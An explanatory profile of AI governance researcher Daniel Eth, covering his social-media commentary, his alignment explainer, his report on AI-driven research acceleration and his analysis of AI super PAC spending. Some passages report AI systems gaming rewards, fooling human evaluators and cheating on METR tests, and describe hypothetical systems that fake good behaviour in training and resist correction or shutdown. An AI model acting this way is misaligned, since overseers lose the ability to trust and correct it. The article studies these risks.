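# Daniel Eth's AI safety commentary and memes on X

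## Who Daniel Eth is and who reads him

Daniel Eth is an AI governance researcher who studies the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. He posts on X as @daniel_271828, where the digits are the first six of the mathematical constant *e*. The account mixes jokes and memes with short arguments about AI safety, meaning work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Eth also posts on Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X. His biography there includes "AI alignment & memes" and a quote, supposedly from the chatbot Bing/GPT-4, describing him as "known for his humorous and insightful tweets". He states in his display name that Eth is his actual last name (ETH is also the trading symbol of a cryptocurrency).

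The same biography lists no present employer and one past one, the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre for research on threats to human survival that closed in 2024. While there, Eth helped lead a project on modelling the risks of "transformative" AI, roughly AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), maps the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI and how they depend on one another. Each hypothesis is a node in a diagram, and an arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should change the probability someone gives to the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, people disagree about whether a very capable AI system would pursue goals of its own. The answer bears on whether it would try to redesign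 itself, which bears on how suddenly its abilities might grow, which bears on the chance of catastrophe. The team built the map in software that accepts probability estimates, so a user who doubts one hypothesis can trace the effect on the rest. Eth was responsible for fitting the parts together, and he wrote the instalment on possible routes to human-level machine intelligence.

In March 2025 the research organisation Forethought published a report Eth wrote with Tom Davidson on whether automating AI research would make AI progress speed up by itself. Forethought's author page for him lists that one article and no staff position.

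### The case for worrying, in five steps

The fullest statement of Eth's views is *The Importance of AI Alignment, explained in 5 points*, an introduction he published in February 2023 for readers with no background in the subject. He uses "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do what its designers intend. He argues step by step that advanced AI is possible, that it might be only decades away, that it might be hard to direct, that it could be catastrophic if badly directed, and that people can do useful things about this now.

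Eth uses "advanced AI" to mean systems that can do almost all the cognitive work humans do, including that of scientists, novelists and chief executives. He argues that such systems are possible because the brain, a physical object that processes information, is already a machine with these abilities.

On timing, he claims only "decent odds", meaning a double-digit percentage chance within a few decades. He cites a 2016 survey in which most leading AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2061, and the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users then gave even odds of it by 2042. He also calculates that a $100 million project could buy about 10^25 computer operations at 2023 prices (10^17 per dollar). Extrapolating from the scores of two language models, GPT-3 and PaLM, he estimates that near-perfect performance on most of the reasoning tasks he considers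 would take between 10^28 and 10^31 operations, or a thousand to a million times as many. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it would take 25 years to grow a thousandfold and 50 years to grow a millionfold.

This calculation has held up poorly, though Eth said at the time where it might go wrong. It assumes that algorithms don't improve and that the budget stays fixed, and relaxing either assumption brings the date closer. He also noted that the estimate could be too early, because high scores on these tasks might not amount to advanced AI. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, now hosts a version of the piece to explain why it teaches alignment. In that version Eth gives the Metaculus date as 2032, ten years earlier than in the original, but the 25-to-50-year estimate is unchanged. Counted from 2023, that estimate points to 2048 at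 the earliest. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since they measure different things under different assumptions, but a newcomer who reads them together might be confused.

The third step, that advanced AI might be hard to direct, gets the most space and has the best evidence, because much of it concerns failures that had already happened on a small scale. An AI system trained to score points in a boat-racing game ignored the course and spun in circles, collecting the same bonuses over and over. Having people judge the behaviour can also fail, because they can be fooled. A robot hand trained this way to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked as if it was grasping. Some learned goals go wrong only when circumstances change. One system learned to solve mazes in which the cheese always lay towards the upper right corner. When the researchers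 moved the cheese, the system often still navigated competently to the corner.

Eth thinks an advanced system would probably understand what people wanted, but that understanding wouldn't be enough to make it want the same things, just as learning why humans evolved to like sweets doesn't put people off them. A system that noticed the gap between its own goals and its designers' might have reason to behave well during training and pursue its own goals afterwards, though he labels this part speculative.

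The argument depends on its fourth step more than that step's length suggests. People usually release a technology first and fix it later. Eth points out, for example, that modern seatbelts arrived 43 years after the Model T Ford. He argues that advanced AI could remove the chance to fix anything, because a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to stop people from changing those goals or switching it off. His headings describe what AI "might" or "could" do, but in this step he is more confident, writing that badly directed systems would likely see the threat and would successfully prevent it. A reader can accept every example in the third step and still doubt this, since none of the systems in the boat, robot hand and maze examples resisted correction. Eth also cites a survey in which most of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 1 in 20 chance of human extinction or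 some similarly permanent loss of power. The survey answers the charge that the worry is a fringe one, which is why he cites it. It's weaker evidence that the mechanism would work as he describes, and he acknowledges considerable disagreement among experts.

He ends by listing work under way: studying the inner workings of AI systems, training them to be honest, and using governance to reduce the pressure on companies to cut corners in a race.

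### Whose intentions?

Eth argued in December 2022 that "alignment" should refer to what a system's designers intend, not to "human values". This narrower meaning makes the problem easier to state and test, because nobody has to settle what humanity values before asking whether a system did what its designers intended. But a system perfectly aligned in this sense would also carry out a designer's bad intentions. Eth accepts this, and in a footnote to the introduction he treats deliberate misuse as a separate, potentially catastrophic danger that belongs to governance. On his account, solving alignment would not make AI safe, and someone would still have to decide who may build it and under what rules.

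Eth does not always take the positions people might expect of an AI safety advocate. He describes himself as pro-America, pro-tech and pro-AI safety. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, he sees some advantage in companies that set out to build human-level AI, because he thinks they take its particular dangers more seriously than a firm like Meta does. He also welcomes better security at OpenAI, because he expects a race to be less close if America's adversaries can't steal from American labs. On Bluesky in April 2025, he discussed AI 2027, a fictional scenario in which a pause in AI development saves humanity. He said the pause worked only because it was almost perfectly timed, and that an earlier one would have thrown away America's lead "for nothing". The next month he was "surprised and pleased" that Anthropic's chief executive,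 Dario Amodei, seemed to oppose a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

His forum comments are long and full of qualifications, which a meme has little room for. In one, he says he doesn't know whether modernising nuclear arsenals raises or lowers the risk of war. In another, he objects to a moderator's statement that a user had been "promoting violence", because the user had described an angry wish and had not urged anyone to act on it. He writes that precise language matters when making a public accusation of that sort.

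### Safety advocates and accelerationists

Many of Eth's posts belong to an ongoing argument on X between AI safety advocates and accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most rules that would slow it. The best-known accelerationist movement calls itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on "effective altruism". It first appeared, as far as is known, in a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous users of the site, then called Twitter. Its supporters believe that technology, especially AI, is the way out of poverty, war and climate change, so delaying it also harms people. Most of them consider the risk of extinction negligible. They say that if the risk were real, free markets would handle it better than a central regulator, and many competing AI systems would be safer than a few under control. They call their opponents "doomers" and "decels", short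 for decelerationists.

That argument about competition is a serious answer to one version of the safety case, in which a single AI system takes over. Eth's introduction contains a reply of sorts, a scenario in which many AI systems, or groups of them, hold one another in balance while humans no longer take part in decisions. Competition might stop any one system from winning, but it wouldn't in itself help humans. The two sides disagree about, among other things, whether this outcome is likely, though on X they spend more time on each other's motives.

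Marc Andreessen is among the most prominent accelerationists and one of Eth's favourite targets. He helped create Mosaic, an early web browser, in 1993, then founded Netscape and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and in 2023 he published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay praising unconstrained technology, which includes the line "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". His firm has invested in OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, according to Louisa Clarence-Smith, in *The first American pope has emerged as one of the most lucid critics ...* (2026). He therefore stands to gain from the policies he recommends, so his arguments should be checked, though his financial interest alone doesn't justify rejecting them.

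### The audience

Eth had about 11,000 followers on X in June 2026, according to a profile of his account on the news aggregator Digg. Clarence-Smith reports that Andreessen has 2 million, about 180 times as many.

Digg counts 103 of Eth's followers, a little under 1%, among the accounts it ranks highly. They include Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, and Ian Hogarth, who led the British government's AI taskforce in 2023, also follow him, as do the journalists Kevin Roose and Cade Metz. Eth is widely followed in this specialist circle but not among the general public.

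The list of followers shows that Eth's posts have a chance of reaching people who build AI, regulate it or write about it, which is true of few accounts with 11,000 followers. It doesn't show whether those people read the posts, agree with them or act on them. Reporters follow people they may want to quote. Ball argued publicly against California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, so his follow is little evidence that he shares the outlook of safety advocates.

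Digg also sorts 200 of his recent posts by tone: 22.9% provocative, 22.2% humorous, 18.7% informing, and the rest under other labels. It does not explain how it assigns the labels. The percentages can't be a simple count of posts, since 22.9% of 200 is 45.8. Perhaps a post can carry several labels, or a fraction of one. The figures give only a rough impression that he provokes and jokes about equally often and informs slightly less.

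A run of 25 Bluesky posts from March to November 2025 gives some idea of what Eth writes about. Eight are from a single thread explaining the Forethought report, and three are about Andreessen. Most of the others are about new AI models, AI companies or the pace of progress, and one is about how much exercise is good for mental health.

Some of Eth's posts reach people who don't follow him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has quoted several of them, and an archive that attaches posts from X to technology news stories has 18 entries for Eth between October 2023 and March 2026. Those entries contain 14 different posts, or about one every two months. Eth recommends his 2023 introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum to people who want somewhere to start, and BlueDot shows it to prospective students who may never have seen his jokes. The introduction received 50 points and four comments on the forum.

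## Jokes and short arguments about AI progress

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini produced some strange images when asked for pictures of historical figures, including Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Google then stopped it from generating images of people. Much of the argument that followed was about whether Google had built its employees' views on race into a product. Eth treated the episode as an alignment failure in two posts. In one, he parodied the kind of excuse people use to reassure themselves about AI. In the other, he stated plainly that companies use blunt safety measures because their alignment techniques are poor.

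In both posts, Eth assumes that the pictures were a mistake by Google's own standards. If Google had wanted them, Gemini would have been aligned in Eth's sense, even if people objected to the intention. Google's explanation supports him. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google had an obvious interest in calling the embarrassment an accident, but it's hard to see what it would have gained from producing these images deliberately.

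The failure may have come from too little testing rather than poor techniques. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned, which suggests Google hadn't tested it enough. Someone who spent an afternoon asking for historical scenes would probably have found the problem. A company in a hurry may use a crude method even when it could develop a better one, so we can't tell from a single failure whether Google was unable to do better or just rushed. The difference matters because poor techniques call for alignment research, while rushing calls for more careful launches. Eth's plain version at least makes a claim about causes that readers can dispute, whereas the parody leaves them to work out what the claim is.

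### AGI as adjusted gross income

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Under the agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Eth joked about the abbreviation, which also stands for "adjusted gross income" on American tax returns.

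The pun rests on a reasonable argument. AGI is supposed to describe what a system can do, and profit is a poor measure of that. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot that falls well short of human ability, or lose money on a system that does everything a scientist does because competitors force prices down. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI by ability, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

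However, a contract needs a test that a court can apply. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most advanced technology was due to end once OpenAI reached AGI, and a vague definition would have invited a dispute over whether OpenAI could end the arrangement just by announcing that it had. The two companies could sensibly adopt the profit figure without believing that it captured what AGI is, because accountants can audit profits and nobody knows how to audit general intelligence. The joke is therefore a better criticism of how the term is used in public than of the contract, and it contains no prediction that could be checked later.

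### GPT-5 and the trend

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after months of promotion by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and many users were disappointed. The next day Eth called the model an "incremental improvement along the same exponential trend" and told readers to compare it with o3, which OpenAI had released that April. Hours later he added that GPT-5 had fallen short of OpenAI's hype but was "*exactly* in line with extrapolations from prior AI advancements". He advised people to discount what Altman said in future, but predicted that fast progress would continue.

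The best-known measure of that trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a page of brief posts on the discussion site LessWrong, compares METR's results for o3 (1 hour 32 minutes) and GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes), which were released a little under four months apart. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though progress seemed to have sped up in 2024, to a doubling perhaps every four months. Starting from o3, the seven-month trend gives about 2 hours 13 minutes for GPT-5, very close to METR's result, while the four-month trend gives about 2 hours 55 minutes.

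So "exactly" is right for the long-run trend, but GPT-5 was somewhat behind the faster one. The comparison also depends on the success rate. The length of task that models could complete 80% of the time rose only from 20 to 25 minutes, which would mean a doubling time of nearly a year. A commenter under tdo's post took that figure as strong evidence against the accelerating curve in AI 2027, the fictional scenario that Eth had discussed in April. The measurements are also too imprecise to justify the word "exactly". For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, METR gave a best estimate of 162 minutes and called the result on trend, but the uncertainty range was 75 to 350 minutes.

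Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, drew a different lesson from GPT-5's launch, calling the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming in an essay published within days. He argued that it still made elementary errors, that models of this kind fail on problems unlike those in their training data, and that making them bigger would not produce AGI. Marcus could accept all of METR's numbers and still hold this view, because Eth's argument also depends on longer software tasks with checkable answers being a fair sample of AI progress in general. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some reason for caution about that premise, because AI agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

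Eth's forecast that fast progress would continue has held up since then. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and that her forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that's more than 17 times GPT-5's figure in 15 months. The older trend of doubling every seven months would have produced roughly a fourfold increase, to 10 hours.

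These comparisons are rough. METR had too few long tasks to measure Opus 4.6 well, and its estimate for that model ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as attempts to extract hidden answers. METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

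A narrower version of Marcus's doubt still stands. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the results don't support the idea that AI progress stopped with GPT-5.

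### Why expect an exponential?

Later in August 2025, Eth posted a thread on why AI progress should be exponential. Noosphere89 (2025) reposted it on LessWrong as *Exponential increase is the default (assuming it increases at all)*. Eth suggests that technologies generally follow a power law, in which output is proportional to inputs raised to some fixed power. For AI, the inputs are money, computing power and researchers, and the output is the time horizon.

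Suppose the power is one half, so that output grows as the square root of inputs. If inputs quadruple every year, from 1 to 4 to 16 to 64, output doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. More generally, if *Y* = *kX*^*a* and *X* grows exponentially, *Y* also grows exponentially, at *a* times the rate. Output grows exponentially here only because inputs do. If inputs stopped quadrupling at 64 and then rose by 48 a year, to 112 and 160, output would rise only from 8 to 10.6 to 12.6.

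Eth gives two reasons for the power law. As researchers use up the easy ideas, they need ever more effort to find the next one, so a steady flow of ideas takes exponentially growing effort. And each idea tends to improve a technology by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, so a steady flow of ideas produces exponential improvement. He also points to solar panels, whose price has fallen by a similar percentage with each doubling of production, and to economic growth. He says the inputs grow exponentially because computing gets cheaper at a roughly exponential rate and because progress creates hype, which attracts more money and researchers. He admits the hype argument is fuzzier, since hype could also produce growth that isn't exponential.

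The obvious weakness in Eth's argument is that the inputs to AI progress may not keep growing. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train models doubles every six months, and notes that such growth becomes exponentially harder to sustain. Noosphere89 agrees with Eth's general argument but expects the rapid growth in computing power to end by 2030 and progress to slow afterwards. Eth had addressed this worry in May 2025, citing a finding by the research group Epoch that better algorithms had contributed about half as much to language models as added computing power had. By that ratio, progress would slow to a third of its pace if computing power stopped growing. He thought this slowdown was a "decent amount" but not enough to justify the slogan "2030 or bust".

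He called that calculation naive, and it is, because it treats algorithms and computing power as separate. Researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, which need computing power, so algorithms might also improve more slowly if computing power stopped growing. Whether they would is one of the main uncertainties in Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* In the appendix, Eth and Davidson defend a version of the power law with more hedging than in the thread. They call most of the evidence speculative or indirect and accept that the pattern could be an artefact. Their version concerns the capacity of AI software, and assuming that task length follows the same law is a further step.

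### A report in 14 posts

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all of it. Better AI would do better research, which would produce still better AI, but the easy improvements would run out. If the feedback is stronger than the diminishing returns, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of computer chips. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion. If the diminishing returns are stronger, progress fizzles out. Eth announced their report in a 14-post thread in March 2025.

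The report summarizes this contest with a single number, *r*, which is how many times software capacity doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. The threshold is *r* = 1. Suppose *r* is 2. Doubling total effort then quadruples software capacity, so the AI researchers work four times as fast. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much work but takes half the time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. If *r* is one half, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

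To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, using the number of researchers as a stand-in for effort. They conclude that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. After adding an allowance for new capabilities, which efficiency figures don't include, they put *r* at roughly 1 to 4. But computing power was also growing over that period, so researchers could run more experiments and pick the easy improvements at each new scale. To estimate *r* for a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson halve the range to between 0.5 and 2, which includes the threshold.

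Eth and Davidson doubt that a shortage of computing power for experiments would necessarily prevent AI progress from accelerating. With more efficient software, each experiment needs less computing power, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment runs, or work on methods that need few large experiments. These workarounds might slow progress, though, and Eth and Davidson leave the question open.

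Training time is the other bottleneck. A new model can take months to train, which would seem to rule out many generations in a year. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and put ten times as much effective computing into the model. They think training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Their argument depends on efficiency improving fast enough to allow both shorter runs and better models, which is close to what is in dispute.

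The thread follows the structure of this argument closely. Eth names the opposing forces, explains that the analysis holds hardware fixed, and gives each bottleneck its own post labelled "COUNTERARGUMENT". He also keeps the report's uncertainty, writing that after looking at the evidence "we think this one could go either way". In the report, Eth and Davidson lean slightly more towards an explosion, calling it "at least decently likely" under their assumptions, though they add that they can't be confident either way.

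The order of the posts matters more than their wording. Eth opens by claiming that "empirical evidence suggests this feedback loop could cause an intelligence explosion" despite diminishing returns. On Bluesky, he posts "could go either way" nine minutes later. People are most likely to share the opening post, and someone who sees only that post learns that the evidence favours an explosion but not that the estimate straddles the threshold.

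The thread's brevity also obscures how much the forecast depends on one assumption. Eth calls fixed hardware a "conservative" choice, which is true for the forecast because companies will probably keep buying chips. But the report's data were gathered under different conditions, which is why it halves *r*. Framing the outcome as either an explosion or a fizzle also obscures another of the report's results. Once AI can do all AI R&D, even a fizzle could bring about a year of progress at roughly the present overall pace, so a government that froze the chip supply at that point would not immediately stop AI progress.

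### Acceleration at Anthropic

In 2026 METR examined whether AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

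Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. There is also a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had shown a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused it. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off boost a year later. The public figures alone don't settle the question, though the redacted evidence may.

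Even if METR is right about the cause, its finding doesn't test the claim about fixed hardware, because Anthropic kept adding computing power. METR ruled out only *faster* growth in training compute as the explanation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats progress as the product of training compute and better algorithms. She assumes that discovering algorithms depends about equally on research labour and computing power for experiments. In her simple model, tripling the pace of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. A company that froze its hardware would lose the growth in training compute and would have to find new algorithms with labour alone.

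People also still do part of the research at Anthropic, whereas Eth and Davidson's scenario starts once AI can do all of it. Doubling the pace is not enough for an explosion, which requires the pace to keep rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

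METR's finding better supports a more modest prediction in the 2025 report, that AI would speed up software research well before it could do all of that research. Eth and Davidson also recommended that companies measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders, as an early warning. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were close to such an arrangement, although there is no sign that the report or the thread prompted them.

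## The thread on the AI industry's election spending

Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access. In September 2025, Eth posted a 19-post thread on why the US Congress might soon be unwilling to pass a law requiring companies to grant that kind of access. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had just announced more than $100 million for super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The main one, a network called Leading the Future, had launched that August. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back.

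### From crypto to AI

Eth starts with the cryptocurrency industry, which had almost no influence in Congress a few years earlier. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections. It opposed Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and Katie Porter, who was running for the Senate in California. Both lost, and Eth says the rest of Congress took this as a warning. He exaggerates when he claims that basically no anti-crypto members are now left in either party, since Senator Elizabeth Warren, for one, was still fighting the industry's bills.

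He then points out that Leading the Future shares funders and staff with Fairshake. Transformer's article on the launch, *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*, reports that Andreessen Horowitz backed both groups and that Josh Vlasto, a founder of Leading the Future, had been Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist. It also reports that Chris Lehane had run much of the political work of Coinbase, a major Fairshake donor, before becoming OpenAI's head of global affairs.

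Eth mainly uses the thread to explain why politicians would side with these donors when voters disagree with them. His explanation depends on salience, which is how much an issue affects the way people vote. Suppose 70% of a district wants stricter AI rules, but only 1% would switch candidates over it, and a donor who opposes the rules can pay for advertisements that sway 3%. A politician who wants to keep the seat should please the donor. If 5% would switch over AI, the politician should side with the voters. Eth thought immigration and abortion were salient enough for voters to win, and that crypto and AI ("at least for now") were not.

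The advertisements don't need to mention the donor's issue, and Eth says savvy donors keep it out of them. Fairshake paid for attacks on whatever would hurt an opponent most. One of its advertisements called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully", according to Transformer, and falsely suggested that the candidate had taken money from drug and oil companies. An industry can therefore punish people who oppose it even when its position is unpopular.

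Eth argues that a few brave members of Congress wouldn't change much, because a bill needs a majority and the support of congressional leaders, who want donors' money for close races. He concludes that unless something changes, the AI industry might have an effective veto over almost all AI legislation, with some negotiation at the margins or where the industry doesn't mind. He also expects old disputes to return, such as the one over the proposed ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

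The Wall Street Journal had already described Leading the Future as modelled on Fairshake at its launch, and Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen had predicted that other industries would copy crypto. Eth added an explanation of why the method should work for AI and the condition under which it would fail. His weakest evidence is hearsay that politicians were already asking consultants how to be "pro-AI". He doesn't say who told him.

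### Objections on LessWrong

A LessWrong user reposted the whole thread there with Eth's permission. One commenter doubted that $100 million could buy so much. The commenter said that studies usually find campaign spending matters surprisingly little, and that other industries would be using Fairshake's method if it were this cheap and effective. Another reader looked for a source for the claim about studies and couldn't find one.

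Two replies defended Eth. One argued that if money alone does little, Fairshake's staff must have been unusually good at politics, which makes it more worrying that some of them moved to Leading the Future. The other argued that the studies may mostly concern issues that voters care about, where Eth's own argument predicts that money will do little. The point about other industries is also weaker now. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Public Citizen has since analysed new corporate super PACs built on Fairshake's model, so other industries may just have been slow to adopt it.

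Another commenter guessed that no amount of money could stop legislators from regulating AI forever, because it would eventually get too scary to leave alone. Eth could accept this, since fear can make an issue salient. The fear might still come too late to be useful.

### New York and the campaign against Alex Bores

In December 2025, three months after the thread, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. This is only a weak test of Eth's forecast, because the forecast was about Congress and the state legislature had passed the bill in June, before Leading the Future existed. The final version left out an audit requirement, as Dean Ball noted in a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #168* (2026).

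The campaign against the Act's sponsor is a better test. Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman, was running for Congress in Manhattan, and in November 2025 Leading the Future publicly pledged to stop him. One of its ads said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building technology for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores had worked at the data company Palantir from 2014 to 2019. He says he never worked on its ICE contract and left because he objected to it, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's founding backers, co-founded Palantir. Vlasto said the group chose the subject because it was "going to be a potent issue" in a Democratic primary.

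That is the sort of advertisement Eth had described. But Leading the Future had already said publicly that it was attacking Bores over AI, so leaving AI out of the advertisements hid very little. Bores's supporters used the omission against the group. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the group avoided the subject because its position was "wildly unpopular".

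Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, while groups that favour stricter AI rules spent more than $18 million for him, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Fortune (2026) puts the spending for Bores at $19 million. Most of that money came from Public First, a rival network with ties to Anthropic that launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it.

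Bores narrowly lost the primary on 23 June 2026, finishing second of five candidates. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. Leading the Future had defeated Bores but gained nothing obvious on policy. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wouldn't be crazy to argue that the group should have backed Bores.

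The campaign was meant to frighten other politicians, though, so the result in one seat matters less than what they concluded from it. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the loss a tactical defeat but a "strategic victory". Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Both men had obvious motives for their claims, so Leading the Future's own behaviour is more informative. Its election-night statement didn't mention Bores, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale.

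The day before the vote, the journalist Kelsey Piper argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026) that Fairshake succeeded because most voters weren't paying attention to crypto, whereas Americans were beginning to care intensely about AI. She called Leading the Future "a bet against AI's own importance". Her reasoning about salience is the same as Eth's, and they disagree only on whether AI's salience was still low. Since she wrote before the result, the "failure" in her title can't depend on who won.

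Some politicians still seemed anxious not to offend Leading the Future. In May 2026 the group endorsed Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, whose office at first gave a Transformer reporter a fairly critical statement. The reporter then asked Leading the Future for comment. About seven minutes after the group replied, Hoyle's office asked to replace her quote with a more appreciative one. Mowshowitz quotes the reporter's account, along with Piper's warning that the timing could be a coincidence. A group affiliated with Leading the Future had spent almost $300,000 supporting Hoyle. If she softened her statement to please a donor, that fits Eth's theory, but she would have had little reason to distance herself in the first place if the issue were truly low-salience.

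### The November elections and Congress

By autumn the AI super PACs had mostly withdrawn from close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that she lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

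Graham's defeat is only limited evidence of AI's effect on the election. Democrats won control of Congress that night, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and most of the Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. Several billionaire-backed candidates with no particular connection to AI policy also lost. Public First's successes are limited evidence for the same reason. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, and he lost, but so did plenty of Republicans it hadn't spent against.

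The results also raise doubts about the crypto story Eth started from. Sherrod Brown ran for the Senate again in Ohio and won, even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 of the races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing campaigns. Fairshake had taken credit for Brown's defeat in 2024, but he might have lost anyway, since Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that year.

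The sceptic on LessWrong therefore made a reasonable objection, and rising salience doesn't answer it, because nobody has shown that Ohioans were voting on crypto. Fairshake's money may have had much less effect in 2024 than Eth and many politicians believed. Even so, politicians' belief in the threat could have been enough to keep Congress quiet for two years.

The forecast looks better on legislation. In June 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This was roughly the renewed battle Eth had predicted. In September some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Late that month News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only plausible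 action before the elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's electricity costs.

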